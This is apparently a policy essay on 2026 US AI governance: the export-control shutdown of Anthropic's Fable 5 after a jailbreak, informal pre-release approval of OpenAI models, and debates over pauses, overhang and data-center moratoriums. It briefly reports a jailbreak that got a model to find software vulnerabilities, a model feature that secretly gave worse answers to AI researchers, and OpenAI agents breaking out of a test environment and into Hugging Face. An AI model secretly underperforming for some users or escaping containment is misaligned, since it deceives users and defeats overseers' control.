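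The courts disagreed about that too. The government told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, and noted that it had tolerated years of safety advocacy before the contract dispute. Lin was unconvinced because the Pentagon had praised Claude during the two years the restrictions were in place and had recorded no supply-chain concern until the argument became public. She also stressed that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before Amodei's statement. The D.C. Circuit's majority sided with the government, attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

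If Anthropic had refused quietly, it would probably still have lost the contract, but it might have avoided the public campaign and the order to civilian agencies. Its public criticism of the military's demands therefore seems to have hurt it. But criticizing those demands is different from asking for regulation, and a law could have prevented the dispute. The clause the Pentagon wanted covered only lawful uses, so if Congress had already banned AI-driven mass surveillance and fully autonomous killing, Anthropic could have accepted it without giving up either restriction.

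## What happened when the government blocked a model without a law written for it?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide, using a rule about exports to foreigners. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any plan to license AI models.

### A voluntary program

The administration had briefly considered something stricter. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs. The White House then backed away from the idea, as Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recounts.

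Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, instead gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary program (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026, Section 3). The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the program would not cover developers that declined to take part.

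Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3, so agencies kept whatever powers they had under other laws, and section 5 explicitly preserved those powers. Section 5 also gave companies no right to enforce the order in court.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defending their software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems) blocked requests that looked like hacking, along with many harmless ones. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (Axios' *How Amazon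 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

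Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and cited only a "national security threat". The government says officials had already spent hours asking for the company's cooperation. David Sacks said Amodei refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune (2026)). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

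The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic found that several older or weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had shown how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The published technical evidence supports Anthropic's position, though Anthropic produced most of it.

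### How an export rule reached Americans

Export controls normally stop a company from sending something abroad. But US law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter required a license for both kinds of export.

Suppose a hospital in Ohio had 50 programmers who used Fable, and one of them was an Indian citizen on a work visa. Anthropic would have needed a license to let Fable answer her questions. It had no reliable way to tell her from her colleagues, and a mistake could bring criminal penalties, so it could comply only by cutting off all 50. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who might have helped fix the problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the rule would force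 a full cutoff and wanted Americans to lose access too.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a rule on military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

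It is doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as an export. The user never receives the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal framework plausible on its face, especially for the weights and perhaps for answers that would help someone build hacking tools. Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A Biden-era rule that put model weights on the export control list would have been a better fit, but the Trump administration had repealed it.

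A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington the weekend after the shutdown, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies, as well as their foreign employees and Anthropic's, to use Mythos 5 again. His letter allowing this didn't mention Fable (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

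Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that researchers at CAISI, the federal AI testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown made Fable only slightly safer.

The company also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. When Lutnick restored Mythos, he had cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases, so these promises were probably among the conditions for lifting the block. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,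 notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long fight with the government expensive.

### Did Anthropic ask for this?

Some critics thought Anthropic had got what it wanted. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that the company "directly asked for this to happen", because days earlier Amodei had called for government power to block dangerous models. Siegler's *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me* quoted the proverb "be careful what you wish for" and blamed Anthropic's comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons. On this view, advocates made state control of AI seem normal, and the government then used it against them.

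But Amodei had asked for a power tied to outside testing, with safeguards against political favoritism. The June decision was not based on formal testing, and the government was already in a bitter dispute with the company over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

Officials also had their own reasons to intervene. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations that were not on the administration's approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. None of this depended on anyone's licensing proposal, and the call that set off the crisis came from an investor worried about a security flaw.

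Anthropic's warnings about Mythos probably mattered more. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and an official told Axios that rival models didn't reach the bar Mythos had set. When Anthropic then released a public version and called the jailbreak minor, a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness". A company that had said less about the danger might have kept its model on sale. That is a disadvantage of being candid about risk, which is separate from the disadvantage of asking for a law.

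### The missing drug regulator

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the earlier proposal to regulate AI developers by company size, makes the opposing argument in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He asks readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company announces a drug that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one, so the company first gives it only to selected patients. The government responds with a voluntary safety review, but the company skips it and releases the drug more widely. A few patients end up in the hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without making clear what would satisfy it.

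The real FDA has less freedom because Congress has specified the grounds on which it may reject a drug. The agency must explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, and he thinks Anthropic was naive to release Fable without explicit approval while feuding with the administration. He argues that a statute restrains the government as well as the company. Officials had no AI licensing law, but they still blocked a model by using the closest law they had, which contained few instructions.

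People who disagree about regulation largely accepted this. Transformer, which argues that dangerous models probably need government oversight, called the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime. Out of Control opposes licensing but also calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated the company's support for a government power to block unsafe models through a "statutory process".

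The table sets what happened beside a process with the FDA's safeguards.

| Step | June 2026 | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Officials helped test Fable's safeguards, but no law set a standard for passing | The developer knows the tests and the threshold in advance |
| Someone reports a flaw | Amazon's chief executive calls the Treasury secretary | Technical staff reproduce the flaw and check whether other models share it |
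| Notice | 90 minutes, with no details according to Anthropic | Written notice of the legal ground, with time to reply |
| Decision | A letter that gave no specifics of the danger | Written reasons based on evidence |
| Challenge | Private talks with several agencies | An appeal to officials who didn't make the decision, then to a court |
| Return to the market | No published criteria | The developer meets conditions stated in the decision |

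Checking the flaw would probably have mattered most. If Anthropic's results are right, a competent reviewer would have found within days that the same ability was still available elsewhere without Fable.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about many of these gaps on June 18. The 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) cover the evidence for the decision, when officials first raised their concerns, whether other models had the same capability, and who could restore access.

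Ball's analogy has weaknesses. The patients in his story get hurt, but Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result. A drug also mostly endangers the people who take it, while a hacking tool endangers people who never chose to use it, so the government has a stronger case for acting before anyone suffers. Hackers, unlike side effects, can look for ways around safety measures, and Anthropic itself doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to them, so no test before release could settle whether a model is safe. On the other hand, a developer can repair a model's safeguards for every user at once, which makes a total ban harder to justify.

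AI emergencies may also leave no time for the FDA's usual procedure. But drug law lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, and the company then gets an expedited hearing. A similar rule for AI would have allowed a shutdown on June 12 and required officials to defend the shutdown at a hearing soon afterward.

A statute would restrain officials only if they had to use it. If Congress wrote a careful procedure for blocking models and left export law as it is, the Commerce Department could ignore the procedure and send another letter. Section 3(c) of Trump's order failed to protect Anthropic for much the same reason. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only legal way to block a model, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers.

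### Who should judge the next jailbreak?

Ball distinguishes questions that suit politicians, about what is fair or how much risk to accept, from technical questions such as how serious a jailbreak is. He had been angry about a separate feature of Fable, which at first secretly gave worse answers to people doing AI research. Whether that is fair can be judged without an audit. But in June, busy generalists who already disliked Anthropic had to settle a technical question in about a day.

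For technical questions, he favors private verification bodies that compete under public supervision, an idea he takes from Gillian Hadfield. Developers could still choose the most lenient body, as they might under Illinois's audit law, so the supervision would have to be good.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, would rely more on the state. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she calls for an agency with enough expertise to examine how companies build and test their models, backed by outside audits and legal liability. She also wants the most capable models inside each company assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, because companies are always in a hurry to launch and could easily rush a check just before release. Regular checks would also cover models that a company uses internally or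 that someone might steal.

An expert agency would cost far more than the government now spends. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan assigns it (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

Whoever judges jailbreaks will need a common scale. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. One source told Axios that a shared framework might have prevented the export controls. But the companies writing this framework would also be judged by it, so an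 outside body should at least set the score that triggers government action.

Some legislators want to give the government its own shutdown power. Democrat Ted Lieu, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

### Approval that officially doesn't exist

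Then, on June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It still described the arrangement as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported.

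CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and GPT-5.6 launched publicly two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). But a week earlier Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) called the system "essentially a licensing regime".

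OpenAI's process was faster and calmer than Anthropic's, and Altman called it "very productive", but it gave OpenAI even less legal protection. Anthropic had an order it could have challenged in court, whereas a company that has agreed to wait has no decision to appeal, no written reasons to dispute and no deadline to hold officials to.

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects developers to keep asking officials before releasing models, because none will risk having a model blocked as Fable was. He thinks officials may find that they don't need to forbid a release if they can delay it by testing slowly. The framework that Trump's order required was due on August 1. Leicht wrote in early August that the administration had refused to publish it, so outsiders couldn't check what officials were asking of developers. Releases have continued, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November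 9, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026).

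## Can pressing for regulation make AI more dangerous?

Some of the people who most fear AI also oppose many attempts to regulate it. They doubt that governments will write the rules advocates want, or they expect even good rules to push development somewhere worse. Arguing that AI is dangerous doesn't address their objections, because they already agree.

### What governments do with safety rules

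Maxwell Tabarrok, who blogs about economics, argued in *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* that fear of AI is a poor reason to give governments more control over it. He wrote that governments favor small organized interests over the general public, and the next few years over the distant future. By that reasoning, they are worst at handling problems like a catastrophe that might come in ten years and would hurt everyone. He cited environmental review law, which ended up obstructing clean energy.

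The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main American environmental review law, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A wind farm can need the same study as a coal mine. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn writes that oil and gas projects have exemptions that many similar renewable projects lack.

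1a3orn tells short stories about how AI rules might go the same way. In one, a safety researcher wants to keep investigating a new model's worrying abilities. Her manager orders her to fix its face recognition instead, because the regulator won't approve the release otherwise. In another, a small team can't get permission to use enough chips for a harmless experiment on how models work inside, while large AI companies and military contractors get approval. The stories are fiction, so they don't show how likely these outcomes are, but Amodei has voiced a similar worry about rules written too early.

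The environmental comparison fits some AI rules better than others. NEPA can hold up a wind farm because the project needs federal approval. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't make anyone wait for approval, so they might waste a safety team's time but can't keep a safer model off the market. A licensing agency, or one that rationed chips, could do that. NEPA is also only one environmental law. The Clean Air Act limits pollution directly instead of requiring studies, and American air has become much cleaner since Congress strengthened it in 1970.

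In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post reviewing a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander expected regulators to fail in the opposite way. He wrote that regulation usually prevents the harm it targets but also prevents many good things. San Francisco's housing regulators, for example, rarely approve bad buildings because they rarely approve any. Regulating AI this way would be depressing for someone who mainly worries about AI spam, but someone who expects AI to cause extinction might accept it.

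This reply assumes that officials are focused on the right danger. The regulator in 1a3orn's story is as slow as San Francisco's, but it is focused on face recognition. So the two sides disagree less about whether regulators will be cautious than about which risks they will be cautious about, which depends heavily on how narrowly a law defines the risk.

### Would weak rules get in the way of strong ones?

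Mikhail Samin wants a ban on superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, he warned fellow advocates against promoting other AI rules without mentioning extinction.

Samin wrote that a law covering only biological weapons and jailbreaks, with no way to tighten it, "just makes everyone die a bit later". In Samin's example, advocates persuade legislators to pass such a law. OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies comply and continue building more capable models. When the advocates return to ask for a limit on those models, they have to explain why they never mentioned their main worry, and why the country must still give up the economic benefits after the companies have solved the problem the law addressed.

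Commenters replied that advocates can talk about both kinds of risk, and that working on modest bills earns them experience and contacts. One commenter supposed an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous gradually, and assumed that modest rules would then avert disaster half the time but would fail if the danger came suddenly. On those assumptions, modest rules give a 40% chance of survival, much better than holding out for a complete solution that has a 5% chance in either case. Samin disagreed that a gradual danger would be so manageable. After talking to people in policy, though, he thought it might be fine to start a meeting with other risks and then bring up extinction. He has since added notes saying the post no longer fully represents his views.

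His original advice also has a practical drawback. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilizing them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. Advocates who worry most about extinction therefore have an incentive to talk about something else.

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, gave 80,000 Hours a different reason to go slowly, which is that "regulation invites path dependency". A future model might learn new skills on the job by keeping far more text in its working memory, or by continually changing its weights. A model that changes its weights would need quite different rules, since it would not stay the same after passing a safety test. A law passed now might assume the wrong kind of model. Ball also worries that early rules could harm open-weight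 models, which might keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, though he admits that open models might prove a bad idea. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that AI won't stop changing any time soon, that waiting until a risk is clear could mean acting too late, and that early laws let governments learn from their mistakes.

*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* found the evidence inconclusive on whether small rules lead to bigger ones. The most relevant study it cites is a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The review's results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect.

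The post also argues that advocates gave up little by supporting SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither bill was competing with a stronger one. That isn't quite true of the RAISE Act, which started out stronger before New York settled for something close to SB 53. Illinois, however, added an audit to the same template, and California has since taken a step toward audits, though the hack of Hugging Face may have prompted that more than SB 53 did. So New York stopped at a weak law, while Illinois and California used one as a starting point. None of these laws limits how capable a model may be, which is the rule Samin cares about.

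His argument is much stronger where a weak law forbids a better one. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a state that wanted stricter audits would have needed Congress to change the law, no matter how worried its voters were.

### Can a warning work as an advertisement?

Samin also worried that a government told about a dangerous technology might want to own it first. He once persuaded an advocacy group to change a web page that predicted criminals would use AI to hack practically everything. He thought the claim was technically wrong and might encourage investment in AI for cyberattacks. He expected intelligence agencies to hear what AI could do "ten times louder" than why it was dangerous.

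If he is right, we would expect officials to cite the danger as a reason to build or buy AI. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, they mostly gave other reasons for moving fast. Trump talked about winning and called the danger a hoax, so the warnings are unlikely to be why he wanted to move fast. Hegseth praised Claude after the military had used it for some time.

The Mythos model comes closest to what Samin feared. After Anthropic warned about it, the government set up its voluntary program for early access to such models. Early access helps officials protect their systems, but it could also help them plan attacks. Officials also restricted who could use Mythos, so the warnings didn't simply start a race, and they would probably have noticed its hacking ability without Anthropic's help. Intelligence agencies make many of their investments in secret, so public statements can't settle what they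 do.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

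Each experiment divided people into four groups. One read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

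As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the second increase could easily be chance. In every group in the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

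There was some evidence of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. It also did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose slightly.

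This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it doesn't cover officials. People can rate every risk highly, but legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

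State legislatures were busy with data centers and companion chatbots in 2026, which is rough evidence that concern about extinction had not taken over their agendas. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination did almost disappear, but the Trump administration's hostility to them is a better explanation than extinction warnings.

Some critics add that extinction talk makes AI sound powerful and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

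### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made the best-known case that a pause would backfire. Her essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, was part of the 2023 debate that Alexander reviewed. Everyone in that debate thought AI was dangerous, but the organizers couldn't find a participant to defend the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter.

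Belrose argued that safety researchers learn by trying an idea on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A ban on models stronger than GPT-4 would have left them testing ideas on GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". Before 2020, researchers had no general AI system to study, and she thought their theories mostly misled the field.

Commenters thought Belrose underestimated how much work remained. One guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of research. Another pointed out that a pause would also hold back AI's capabilities, so safety research wouldn't fall any further behind. Belrose conceded in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* that she expected research of "considerably lower quality" rather than a return to pure theory.

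Later events have supported both sides. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how a swarm of agents would break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But Belrose thought that almost all the catastrophic risk came from sudden jumps in capability, and the agents escaped without one. Her argument also weakens as models improve, because researchers can learn more from existing ones. For this reason, Amodei now wants a slowdown, though he accepts that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

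Belrose also expected a pause by the United States and some of its allies to push AI work abroad. She thought illegal labs would rent chips in other countries, the least cautious researchers would leave first, and other governments would use the opportunity to attract AI companies. David Manheim, another participant, pointed to successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, brought up nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to stop them. AI is more like nuclear weapons in one respect, because a country that cheats could gain a large military advantage.

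A pause shorter than the West's lead over China might end before China caught up. But Alexander noted that nobody may know how long that lead is or how close dangerous AI is.

A worldwide ban would keep AI work from moving to countries with looser rules, but Belrose feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Alexander thought it much more likely that countries wouldn't sign a treaty imposing the ban, or that the treaty wouldn't work.

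### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose's third argument is about "hardware overhang", meaning computing power that builds up while developers aren't allowed to use it. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause on training, developers could train much larger models for the same money as soon as the pause ended.

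Suppose a developer spends the same amount on every new model, and that amount buys 1 unit of computing power today. A five-year pause then forbids training with more than 1 unit. The table shows the largest model the developer could train with and without the pause.

| Years from now | No pause | Pause lifted all at once | Pause lifted over five years | Progress resumes at its old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
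| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

If the government lifts the pause all at once, the developer goes straight from 1 unit of computing power to 4. Researchers never get to study a model trained with 2, which might have shown them a problem while it was still small. A ten-year pause would end with a sixteenfold jump. Lifting the pause gradually avoids the jump, but computing power then quadruples every 2.5 years instead of doubling, so safety researchers still have less time at each level. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage to lift a pause gradually.

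A fourfold jump isn't very frightening by itself, since OpenAI used roughly 60 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as it had used for GPT-3. But the jump would be much bigger if researchers kept improving their methods on small models during the pause. If those improvements doubled every year what each operation could achieve, five years of them would multiply the jump by 32, making it 128-fold. So the size of the jump depends heavily on whether a pause stops research or only large training runs.

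Estimates for the chips alone also vary widely. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* assumed three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, and calculated that a dollar would then buy 64 times as much computing power. At Belrose's rate, it would buy about 2.3 times as much. The commenter's figure looks far too high, because Nvidia has usually taken about two years to produce a new generation.

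The most thorough reply, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, questions whether the catch-up would happen at all. It searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid recovery. The best match is the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on the record in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

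AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. A ban also drives investors and talented people out of a field, and the field's suppliers lose a customer. Jet engines kept improving during the war because racing cars were never an important market for them, but AI is a major market for advanced chips, so a ban on AI development would probably slow progress in chips as well.

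That last reason has become less convincing. If a pause covers only the training of new models, companies will still buy chips to run existing models for their customers, and chipmakers will still have reason to improve their chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes full catch-up and a return to the old rate of progress as simplified extremes, with the likely outcome somewhere between them.

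Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, also told Belrose that her objections applied mainly to pauses with a low limit on training compute. Suppose dangerous AI will take 10^30 operations to train. A limit of 10^23, well below what GPT-4 needed, would be easy to evade and would let other countries move ahead. A limit of 10^28 could still delay the danger, with much less risk of either. He suggested a limit that would start around 10^26 and double every year, so that everything wouldn't become legal at once.

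Belrose replied that slowing AI down in general was "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium and harder to argue against, though she thought some overhang would remain. The overhang from the proposals of late 2026 would be tiny, because at Belrose's rate a dollar buys about 7% more computing power after 90 days, the longest wait between models that Amodei has suggested.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

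Nuclear power is another test of the overhang argument. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to 1960s levels. A full catch-up would mean costs falling at once to where the old trend would have taken them by now, and supporters don't expect that.

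Alexander uses nuclear power to show that strict regulators at least prevent disasters. He writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. That overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although it released little radiation. His broader point, that the regulator achieved safety partly by allowing very little, is fair, since no one began building a new American reactor between the late 1970s and 2013.

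Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, took this history as a warning that a temporary pause on AI could last for decades. His worry conflicts with a simple version of the overhang argument, which depends on the pause ending and is strongest if it ends all at once. Critics can hold both views only if they expect a long pause to collapse eventually, as Barnett thought it might.

The comparison also leaves out deaths from coal power. Without the missing reactors, Americans got much of their electricity from coal, which kills far more people per unit of power than nuclear energy does. A regulator that counted only reactor accidents would have missed those deaths. An American AI regulator could make the same mistake if it counted only accidents at American companies while less careful developers abroad took their customers.

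That kind of replacement could happen faster with AI, because people in Ohio can use a foreign AI model the day it is released, while a foreign reactor can supply them with little power. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the United States and its allies have more control over who can train a rival model than they had over who could burn coal.

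## Would moratoriums on data centers or advanced AI reduce the risk?

No government has ordered a general pause on frontier AI, but New York has stopped issuing some of the permits that large new data centers need, and other states may follow. Some people who fear advanced AI hope that building fewer data centers would slow its development. The effect would depend on how easily companies can find computing power elsewhere.

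### What the states have done

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), it pauses discretionary environmental permits from one state department for data centers able to use 50 megawatts (MW) or more, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Projects can still go ahead if they need only local approval, if their state applications were already complete, or if they are meant mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. The order is therefore narrower than the one-year halt to construction that Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) described. It also has no set end date and lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

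| State | Measure | Data centers covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Executive order, in force since July 14, 2026 | 50 MW or more | Until the review ends |
| New York | Bill passed June 4, not yet signed | 20 MW or more | One year |
| Maine | Bill vetoed April 24 | 20 MW or more | Until November 1, 2027 |
| New Hampshire | Two draft bills for 2027 | 20 MW or more in one draft | To the end of 2027 or of 2028 |
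| New Mexico | Governor-elect's promised order and a draft bill | "Large-scale" | Until rules exist; perhaps 18 months in the bill |
| Colorado | Draft bill for 2027 | "Hyperscale", which can mean hundreds of MW | Until regulations pass |

New York's legislature passed its stricter bill 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that on December 2 the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk.

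Maine nearly became the first state to pause data centers. Its bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because of a data center planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. In her veto message, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted that project. The House voted 72 to 65 to override her, well short of the two-thirds it needed (The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*).

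The idea has spread quickly since then. When four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has since promised to order one on her first day in office. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte and the sponsor of one of the two draft bills are both Republicans.

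### Electricity, water and very little about AI

Nearly all of these proposals mention electricity prices and water. Hochul argues in her order that households shouldn't pay for the grid upgrades that data centers need. In May, projects requiring about 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid. Representative Junie Joseph, who is drafting the moratorium in Colorado, told Colorado Public Radio, "The concern is not about the technology itself" (*Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*).

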